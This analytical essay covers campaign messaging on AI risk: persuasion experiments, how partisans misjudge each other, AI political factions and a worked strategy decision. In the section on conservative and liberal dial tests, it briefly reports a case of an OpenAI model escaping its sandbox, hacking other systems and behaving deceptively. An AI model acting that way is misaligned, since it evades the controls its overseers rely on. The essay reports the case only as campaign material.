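Asking people's views before the message as well as after reduces the number of people needed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on persuasion by chatbots, did this with a three-question scale. If the two sets of answers correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first set multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number needed per group from 4,800 to about 1,700. However, some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

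Cheap tests can only detect big differences. Social Change Lab, a British research organization, budgeted $13,175 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight conditions each. That allows at most 200 people per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the difference between any two conditions.

### What conservatives and liberals responded to

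In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with all four groups. The argument began with current problems such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. It then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model misbehaved, turned to possible catastrophes, and ended with six government measures. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

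Adding the incident to the script made the largest difference between the two rounds. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox," a closed-off test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

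The groups still differed on several points:

| Argument or proposal | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from AI company leaders | Fairly convincing | Unconvincing |
| "AI is dehumanizing" | Scored well | Scored slightly lower |
| Government rules | Liked specific measures, but some doubted that companies would obey or officials enforce them | Grudgingly accepted specific measures, but distrusted "more regulation" |
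| Other countries, especially China, getting control of AI chips | Less concerned | More concerned |

Some conservative men worried that nothing would stop China if the United States restrained itself. But most of them supported a binding international agreement, so an advocate would be wrong to take their worry about China as opposition to all rules.

Engagious credits the Hugging Face story with the improvement in the second round. That is plausible, because conservatives can accept a reported event without trusting a technology executive. But the script changed in other ways too. The new version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with the one about dehumanization. Engagious also didn't publish group sizes or dial scores. To isolate the story's effect, it would have to randomly assign people to two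 scripts identical except for that passage.

Participants in the first round supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for only those measures may not need to convince people to worry about it.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation, which did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of rapidly improving health, food production and economic growth, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Real opponents may make better arguments. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo, included a randomized survey of 2,004 British adults. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service was more persuasive across political divides than dramatic visions of a transformed society. American companies could make similarly modest promises,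 so safety advocates should test their case against those as well as the dramatic ones.

### Everyday harms or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs and children instead of extinction. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies shape opinion about AI.

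Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, a method called maxdiff. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and the theme ranked worst or second-worst among most demographic groups.

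The ranking is fairly precise, since each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 60/18). But maxdiff shows how messages compare with one another, not how much any of them changes what people do. If a message about jobs raised petition signing by 5 points and one about extinction raised it by 4, the second could still come last. The test had no control group and didn't ask anyone to sign a petition. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that messages people like more are often more persuasive, but that making a message more appealing doesn't necessarily change attitudes.

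Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One line about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average from about zero to well below zero. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* warns that average scores by issue mostly reflect the quality of the ads that campaigns happened to test, and that the best ads persuade on any topic. Swayable sells message tests, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the therapist line illustrates the problem.

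Two of the study's other findings complicate its advice. People in its focus groups cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, often because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe, so the results don't support dropping catastrophic risk when speaking to Republicans.

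A randomized British experiment gives stronger support for not opening with extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction came last in both the British and American tests, but jobs did much worse in Britain. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, in which case 14 does not mean that reading about extinction had almost no effect. According to the essay, nobody has run a representative experiment of this kind in the United States.

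People who favor talking about extinction directly also have evidence. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Talking about extinction therefore doesn't seem to distract people from jobs or children.

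Messaging can also work on people who give it an hour of attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people at a Harvard talk and discussion. These people chose to attend and started with a high estimate, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a 30-second ad. But it is mildly encouraging for advocates that the shift was largest among people who knew least about the subject.

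The campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Such warnings may work on legislators in private meetings even if they draw few people to protests.

The dispute is partly about the purpose of a campaign. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement would eventually drop extinction risk, because demands that attract public support, such as data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht thinks the safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that organized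 groups will shape what it does.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede Leicht's point. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that it might lead only to age restrictions. The evidence favors opening mass petitions with everyday harms, but it doesn't show that campaigners should leave out catastrophe. The Engagious script, which raised catastrophe halfway through, suggests they don't have to.

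### Agreement without action

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues shows that a message can win support for a policy and still make people less willing to do anything about it. After people had read a political statement about AI, the researchers offered them three petitions. The table compares each statement with reading none:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
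|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The paper's title says that politicizing AI reduces "mobilization potential," but only the optimistic and balanced statements did so. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention the most and had no clear effect on signatures. The drop in signatures under the other two came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand about AI's effect on jobs. Perhaps hearing that the future was uncertain, or bright, gave them a reason to wait. A campaign that chooses a balanced message because it offends nobody should check that the message doesn't also reduce signatures.

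These figures measure what people said they would do. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org, where they had to follow a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the statements' effect on real signing is unknown. In the Social Change Lab experiment, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition, so the gap between saying and signing probably depends a lot on how easy it is to sign.

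The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, though party labels might have changed that.

### From the test to the campaign

The effects of a message can fade within weeks. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, the statements no longer made any detectable difference to policy preferences. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they had given it much more attention than most voters give an ad. The American election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have sped up the forgetting, but campaigns also have to compete with the news.

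*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives reason to doubt that repeating a message will make it persuasive. In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In ordinary life, people choose what to talk about. The researchers recognized that such experiments might also understate the danger, because a familiar chatbot could try to persuade someone for weeks. In their field experiment, eight weeks of attempted persuasion had little effect. Ad campaigns differ from chatbots, but they also have to reach people who would rather be doing something else.

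Opponents will also reply to a message. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence that a policy works raises support about as much as evidence that it doesn't work lowers it. Suppose a safety group's message raises support for mandatory testing by 4 points and an industry reply lowers it by 4. If the group tested only its own message, it would see a 4-point gain, but support among voters who heard both might not change.

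A campaign can test its message with four randomly assigned groups. One sees no message, one sees the campaign's, one sees the opponent's, and one sees both. The group that sees both matters most for a contested issue. Someone who opposes the policy should write the opponent's message, because the campaign's own staff are likely to write a weak one.

### When the other party overhears

A message tailored to one party usually reaches people outside it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns*, Pinar Yildirim explains that swing voters can hear about a speech meant for loyal supporters through news coverage, and may react against it.

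In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, spoke at the National Conservatism conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He wanted to win allies on the right for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. Because many people seem unconcerned about extinction, he spent most of the talk on other things that national conservatives care about. He argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived it.

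The talk compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate. It described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" and called for treating the builders of superintelligence as "traitors to our nation." Miller judged it a success because it drew good questions and interest from conservative media. That response is encouraging, but without a control group it doesn't show whether the message persuaded people.

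Miller then posted the text on an online forum for effective altruists, and readers there and on the related forum LessWrong criticized it. One commenter agreed with appealing to conservative values but objected to the partisan language, arguing that if conservatives come to hate AI as a left-wing project, liberals may start supporting it for the same reason. The commenter suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about chatbots and relationships, and that "on this issue, they are with us." Others objected that the talk attacked "rationalists," a community that includes many people who work on AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who debated Miller on LessWrong, wanted stigma to fall only on people responsible for building superintelligence, not on everyone associated with it.

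Miller replied that different groups need different arguments, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and economic inequality for liberals. This is a reasonable defense of emphasizing different harms, since a Democrat who overhears a speech about the dignity of work has no reason to take offense. But it is a poor defense of blaming liberals, which gives Democrats a reason to reject the rest of the talk.

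Tailoring messages to each party may also have little benefit. In the chatbot experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalizing messages increased their persuasiveness less than other methods did, and the Engagious script worked for both conservatives and liberals. Nobody has measured how Miller's talk affected opinion in either party, and the forum critics are not typical Democrats.

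A randomized test could measure how a talk affects support for AI rules by showing it to members of both parties. Suppose the talk raised support by 4 points among Republicans and lowered it by 6 among Democrats. The rules would then lose more supporters than they gained if more than two Democrats heard the talk for every three Republicans.

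## How accurately people judge the other side's views

A campaign that writes one message for Republicans and another for Democrats relies on its idea of what each party thinks. Americans often badly misjudge the other party's opinions. Politicians and their staff have more reason to get voters' opinions right, but they make large errors too. Almost all the evidence comes from issues other than AI.

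### Measuring a perception gap

A perception gap is the difference between what one group thinks another group believes and what the other group says it believes. *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* (Oshinski) describes how More in Common, a nonprofit that studies political division, measures this gap. It asks Republicans and independents to estimate what percentage of Democrats agree with a statement, such as that law-abiding citizens should have the right to bear arms, then compares their estimates with the percentage of Democrats who say they agree.

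If the real share is *s* and one person guesses *g*, that person's error is *g* − *s*, and the perception gap is the average error across the group. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so if half the group guesses 20 points too high and half 20 points too low, the gap is zero even though everyone is wrong. It therefore helps to also average the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs.

More in Common's 2022 study of how Americans see their history found some very large gaps between partisans' views and what the other side thought they were. 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, but Democrats guessed that 35% did. Similarly, 92% of Democrats wanted every student to learn what the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence did for freedom and equality, but Republicans put the figure at 45%.

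These statements make large gaps between guesses and actual views likely. Nearly everyone agrees with learning from the past, so a wrong guess is almost certain to be too low, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may inflate the measured level of agreement. More in Common also campaigns against division, so it has an interest in finding that the parties agree more than they think. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain an error of 58 points.

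People also misjudge what the other party cares about most. In 2024, inflation was the top priority for both parties, but many Americans thought Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy, and that Republicans cared most about immigration. A strategist who makes the same mistake might assume that Republicans who worry about AI are mainly concerned with cultural issues associated with their party.

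The most ideological people make the largest errors. Oshinski reports that people who follow the news "most of the time" are nearly three times as likely to have distorted perceptions as those who follow it less. This is a correlation, and strong partisans may just follow more news. Either way, political strategists tend to be ideological and to read a lot of news, so they should not assume they are more accurate than the public.

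### Hostility and violence

People can also misjudge what their opponents think of them. For *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each side thought the other's hostility was roughly twice as strong as it actually was. At least 70% of each party overestimated it, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*.

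In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (2022), Mernyk, Pink and colleagues asked partisans how the average member of the other party would answer questions about political violence. Partisans overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245% to 442%. These percentages are large partly because real support was low. For example, on a 100-point scale, a guess of 15 when the true score is 3 is 400% too high but off by only 12 points.

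The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the true figures beside their own guesses. These people became less supportive of violence than a control group, and a month later they were still less willing to take part in it. However, participants were not paid for accuracy, and earlier research had found that paying people for accuracy improves their guesses, so some of the measured gap probably comes from careless or angry answers.

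Other researchers doubt that correcting misperceptions of the other party does much good. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, surveyed 9,810 partisans repeatedly and found that a person's perceptions of the other party were unstable, often moving by 16 to 23 points between surveys. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, changing perceptions had no consistent effect on hostility or on support for violence or undemocratic practices. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information.

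This disagreement is about whether people become less hostile when they judge the other side's views more accurately. Strategists have a simpler use for accurate estimates, which is making decisions. People do revise their guesses when they see the real numbers, but a guess that can drift by 20 points within months will not stay accurate for long. A campaign should check the other party's current views before each major decision, even if its staff had a briefing a few months earlier.

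### Why people underestimate support for climate policy

Climate policy may be a closer comparison with AI regulation, because most of the public supports many of the proposals. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of 6,119 Americans by Sparkman and colleagues. In that survey, 67% supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% did. Republicans and regular Fox News viewers were furthest off, but the average error across several policies exceeded 20 points in every demographic group, including Democrats.

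One possible cause is homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to associate with each other. If people judge public opinion by the people they know, opponents of a policy will meet too many other opponents. Landgren and colleagues tested this explanation with two mathematical models of social networks. In one of them, a supporter's estimate of public support is, on average:

*fh*/(*fh* + 1 − *f*)

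Here *f* is the true share of supporters, and *h* is how many times more likely a supporter is to know a given fellow supporter than a given opponent. If *f* is two-thirds and *h* is 2, supporters guess that 80% of the public are supporters. If opponents are likewise twice as likely to know a given fellow opponent as a given supporter, they guess 50%. The average guess across the public is then 70%, slightly above the true 67%. Homophily can explain why opponents guess lower than supporters, but it also makes supporters guess too high, and they outnumber opponents.

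Supporters in this model would guess 37% only if *h* were about 0.29. That would mean they were more than three times as likely to know any given opponent as any given fellow supporter, which is hard to believe.

People who are unsure of a percentage also tend to guess closer to 50%. This could lower a guess from 67% to 55%, but it cannot bring the average below 50% on its own. When the researchers added this uncertainty and inaccurate starting beliefs to the models, supporters still had to be much less clannish than opponents for the models to produce realistic errors. The models also produced realistic errors when the researchers assumed that news coverage overrepresents opposition to climate policy. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, so the cause of the error remains unknown.

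### Politicians and their staff

Politicians have their careers at stake, and they still misjudge voters. In 2014, Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, what share of people in their district would agree with various policies. They compared the guesses with a national survey of 56,200 people:

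| Policy | Real support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |
| Employers may refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% |

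Every error made the public look more conservative than it was. Democratic politicians erred in this direction too, though Republicans erred more. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others, even though most of them placed it too far to the right.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians overestimate how conservative the public is because they hear too much from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member to express an opinion. This explanation does not fit well abroad. In interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, about four in five overestimated the public's conservatism, although conservatives there did not generally contact politicians more often.

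Congressional staff are no better at judging their constituents' views. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices in August 2016. Of these, 91% underestimated constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing Barack Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

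Aides were less accurate about their constituents' opinions if their own opinions differed, or if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and citizen groups. In an experiment, aides were more likely to treat a message as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary residents. Aides to members in close races were generally no more accurate than other aides.

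Only 9.6% of the invited aides took part, and the study measured district opinion with MRP estimates, which contain some error. That error is too small to explain the result. On carbon dioxide, 72% of aides misjudged district opinion by more than 7 points, the margin the researchers allowed for error in the estimate.

Lobbyists, officials and journalists may make a different mistake, which is to assume that the public agrees with them (a false consensus effect). *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, reexamines a study by Furnas and LaPira of unelected political professionals. Those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about 10 points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the host pointed out that the study gave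 less support to the idea that political professionals generally think the public is more conservative than it is.

The way researchers ask may also exaggerate how badly people misjudge others' views. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages of the drawings were about half as biased as the single guesses. Most politicians still saw their constituents as more conservative than they were, and they tended to start drawing with people whose views were close to their own. A campaign manager could use the same method by asking staff to divide 20 imaginary Republicans among "much more regulation," "a little more," "no change" and "less," instead of asking what Republicans think.

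Politicians are especially likely to misjudge the other party's voters. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 state legislators for *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*. On a 100-point scale of support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, the average voter scored 26, with little difference between the parties. Legislators guessed 48 for the other party's voters and 19 for their own. They therefore saw a 29-point gap where there was almost none, partly because they underestimated their own voters' support for these practices.

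### What to expect for AI

No published survey appears to have asked Republicans and Democrats, or lawmakers and advocates, to estimate the other side's views of AI risk. The closest is Punchbowl News' survey of senior congressional staff, but it asked about the priorities of voters in general, not which rules Republicans or Democrats want.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports officials' own views, not how accurately they judge the other side's. Its surveys do show how quickly an estimate of those views can become outdated. The share of Republican local officials who wanted AI regulated rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. An advocate who still relied on the correct 2022 figure for Republicans would have been 25 points too low a year later.

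More specific claims about AI have to be inferred from other issues, which support different conclusions. Gun background checks and carbon taxes resemble AI regulation in being popular with the public and unpopular with many Republican leaders. That comparison suggests that most people in politics probably underestimate support for AI rules, especially among Republicans. But if false consensus has the stronger effect, safety advocates will overestimate support and industry lobbyists will underestimate it. A safety advocate who is a Democrat might overestimate support in the country as a whole while underestimating it among Republicans.

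A pollster could cheaply measure the perception gap on AI by adding one question to an ordinary survey: "What percentage of Republicans do you think want more regulation of AI?" If 330 Democrats answered and their guesses had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average guess would be 2.7 points. The perception gap is the difference between that average and the real Republican figure. If the real figure came from a sample of 330 Republicans, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points, small enough to detect gaps half the size of those on climate policy.

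### The ideological Turing test

A strategist may know that 61% of Republicans want more AI regulation and still not know why the others don't. The ideological Turing test checks this understanding by having someone state an opponent's view and seeing whether judges can tell them from a person who actually holds it. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation.

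Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed the test in 2011 in reply to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals understood conservatives' views better than conservatives understood liberals'. Caplan suggested joining an online chat with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Readers who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six.

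A written version is easier to run. Suppose a safety group wants to know whether its staff understand Republicans who oppose mandatory testing of AI systems. It could ask ten staff members and ten such Republicans to each write 150 words, without help from a chatbot, on why the government should not require testing. Other Republicans who oppose testing would then read the answers in random order and mark each one as real or fake. The judges have to come from the side the staff are imitating, because the group's own supporters may share its stereotypes and mark answers that repeat them as real.

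The score should compare how often judges accept the imitations and the genuine answers, since they will also reject some genuine ones. If judges accept 75% of the genuine answers and 50% of the imitations, the staff fall short by 25 points. With 200 judgments of each kind, the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points, or somewhat more because the same judges and answers appear repeatedly. Judges should also underline the sentence that revealed each imitation, which will probably be more useful to a campaign than the score.

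*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt, 2012) compared people's guesses with real answers instead of using judges. In the experiment, 2,212 Americans filled in a questionnaire about morality as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. People of all political views exaggerated the moral differences between the two sides, and liberals were the least accurate. This is some evidence against Krugman's claim, but a person can be bad at estimating a group's average and still argue convincingly as one of its members.

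The reverse also happens, which is the main reason not to treat the test as a measure of forecasting skill. A staff member can pass by sounding like one believable Republican. A speech about losing the race to China might fool every judge, even if the staff member had no idea whether 10% or 60% of Republicans hold that view. Language models can likewise write fluently as a partisan while exaggerating the distance between the parties. Judges may even prefer a polished stereotype to a real voter's confused answer. Being able to imitate what opponents say in public also doesn't show that someone knows what they would accept in a private negotiation.

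### Auditing one's own picture

A strategist can measure their own perception gap by predicting the results of other people's polls. Before a poll comes out, they write down the share of each party they expect to give each answer, because almost any result seems obvious afterwards. Several colleagues should do this separately, since group discussion will pull everyone toward the most confident person's view. A small bet on the outcome may encourage more careful guesses.

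Suppose a Democrat who works for an AI safety group had made the following predictions before five questions in the October 2026 polls. The predictions are invented, but the results are real:

| Answer | Republicans: predicted | Actual | Error | Democrats: predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more AI regulation (Navigator Research) | 45% | 61% | −16 | 80% | 74% | +6 |
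| Government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | 50% | 68% | −18 | 85% | 86% | −1 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News) | 40% | 47% | −7 | 65% | 63% | +2 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC News) | 15% | 24% | −9 | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Support limits on building data centers (Reuters/Ipsos) | 35% | 43% | −8 | 72% | 69% | +3 |
| Average | 37% | 48.6% | −11.6 | 70.4% | 66.4% | +4 |

The strategist was off by an average of 11.6 points for Republicans and 4.4 for Democrats. The errors about Republicans were all underestimates of their concern. The strategist expected an average partisan gap of 33 points, but the actual gap was 18. Most of the difference comes from underestimating Republicans' concern, and the rest from overestimating Democrats'.

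If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would miss in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The pattern is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, especially since two of the questions come from the same poll. With ten independent questions, the chance of all ten missing in the same direction would be 0.2%. Sampling error could also explain most of a 7-point miss, but not most of an 18-point one.

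"Yes" is the worried or pro-regulation answer to all five questions, so someone who habitually guesses low would appear to underestimate Republicans' concern. The accurate guesses about Democrats make that explanation unlikely here, but the next round should include questions where "yes" is the unworried answer, such as whether people view AI favorably. The strategist should also check whether their guesses were more accurate than the previous poll's results. If not, they should use the previous poll.

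A consistent error in one direction is fairly easy to correct. The strategist could add about 12 points to future guesses about Republicans, although with only five questions, the right correction could plausibly be from 5 to 18 points. It would be more useful to find the source of the error by asking which Republicans the strategist had in mind while guessing. If the answer is Trump and a few senators, the strategist has been using party leaders to predict voters' views.

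A strategist cannot use polls to correct the reasons they attribute to opponents, so real opponents should correct them. The strategist writes a page on what Republicans who oppose a rule believe, what they fear and what might change their minds, then shows it to several of them. Each crosses out whatever they would not say and adds what is missing. Republicans who already work with safety groups are easy to recruit but unusual in their party, so the readers should include a few who have turned down such work, or an industry lobbyist and some ordinary voters. Their corrections are good evidence about their own reasons but weaker evidence of how many others in the party agree, since even state legislators misjudged their own party's voters.

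## Choosing a strategy when the picture of the opponent may be wrong

A strategist can estimate Republican opinion correctly and still plan against the wrong opponent, because particular senators, donors, activists and companies make the decisions about AI, rather than Republicans as a group. Many of them disagree with others in their own party, so it helps to identify them before choosing a strategy.

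### Factions and lawmakers

In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people and organizations in AI politics into six factions and compares their beliefs, donors, policy positions and internal splits. The guide draws on campaign finance records and press reports, and Gage asks readers to send corrections.

| Faction | Main belief or concern | Role in the 2026 elections |
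|---|---|---|
| Tech right | AI will bring abundance, and one federal law should override state rules | Spent money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president |
| AI safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules now | Spent money from Anthropic and its staff, among others |
| AI ethics | Bias and discrimination | Had influence but no election spending |
| AI populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Spent money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
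| MAGA populists | Child safety, data centers and federal preemption | Supplied voters and candidates, but no super PAC money |
| Pragmatists | The wording of bills | Stayed out of campaigns |

The map is one person's classification, and another analyst might reasonably identify five factions or eight. The institute comes out of progressive campaign technology, so Gage probably knows the populist left better than the populist right. A strategist could ask some MAGA populists to correct the map's description of them before relying on it.

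Gage points out in *The AI Factions*, the September edition of the guide, that the factions use the same words differently. The AI safety faction uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while MAGA populists use it to mean protecting children. The safety faction uses "accountability" to mean testing AI models, while AI populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Two groups could therefore sign a joint statement on accountability and later find that they had agreed on very little.

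Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. It can help predict how individual legislators will vote, which a map of factions doesn't show. The parties' averages were close in four of the five categories (safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, a gap of 1.67 points.

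This seems to contradict Gage, who treats data centers as an issue that unites left-wing and right-wing populists against the tech right. Both can be right, because the alliance is mostly among voters and activists, while the partisan gap is in Congress. Most Republican voters oppose a data center near them, but the average Republican legislator leans toward building more. A campaigner therefore needs a different model of the opponent for a town meeting than for a Senate committee.

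Close averages also don't show that legislators agree. A party whose members all score 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5, and only the split party offers many allies to campaigners on either side. The scorecard is most useful for finding individual members who differ from their party, though it can't show what they would accept in private.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat a coalition as one actor. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes data center protests organized by Humans First, a self-described grassroots conservative group chaired by a longtime Tea Party figure. Its spokesperson predicted that Trump would come to understand what his base wants, but a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had influence in the White House. Someone who treats "the right" as one actor would expect either the protesters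 to defend Trump's data centers or Trump to listen to the protesters.

Democrats and labor unions are similarly divided. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on data centers, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had earlier wanted three years, toured the state to demand more. Gage notes that the building trades want construction jobs from data centers, while two unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance, an AI populist group. A lobbyist would be unlikely to satisfy all of them with the same deal.

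Strategists also tend to assume that opponents reason as they do. Safety advocates were puzzled that David Sacks, a leading tech-right figure in Trump's White House, attacked them so often, since they like technology far more than most of his critics do. Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that Sacks chose them because attacking them carried little political risk. No Republican senator championed AI safety, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party. If so, advocates who tried to win Sacks over by stressing that they liked technology were answering an objection he didn't have.

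Another error is to read disagreement as bad faith. Gage reports that the tech right sees "safety" as disguised regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. The populist left makes a similar charge. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) sees reasonable evidence that Anthropic's claim to be the good AI company is hollow branding, and argues that a mild bill the company circulated shows that it puts business first.

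The bill is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a sincere company might also propose a mild bill if it thought Congress would pass nothing stricter. Suppose a strategist starts by thinking sincerity and branding are equally likely. If a sincere company would propose such a bill 60% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time, the bill should raise the strategist's belief in branding only from 50% to 60% (0.9/1.5). Sometimes opponents are acting in bad faith, but a strategist can often predict what they will do from their incentives without deciding whether they are sincere.

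Finally, many plans leave out the opponent's response. Axios reports that Hochul and Trump briefly sounded similar on data centers, until Hochul ordered the pause. A White House official then said Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country against China. The administration might have attacked Hochul anyway, but a planner should have expected that response. Opponents can also move closer under pressure. After Democrats campaigned on electricity bills, congressional Republicans proposed a bill to stop data center developers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to consumers, but the bill failed.

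### A worked decision

Suppose a campaign for AI safety rules must choose between a push through one party and a coalition with members of both. It scores the possible results from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

| Strategy | Other party united against the rules | Other party divided |
|---|---|---|
| One-party push | 60 | 20 |
| Two-party coalition | 30 | 70 |

If the other party is united, courting its members wastes time, while a partisan campaign gives voters a clear choice. But if some of its members dissent, a coalition can win their votes, which a partisan campaign would lose.

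Let *q* be the probability that the other party is united. The expected scores are:

Push: 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 40*q*

Coalition: 30*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 40*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 50/80, or 62.5%. The campaign should choose the push above that figure and the coalition below it.

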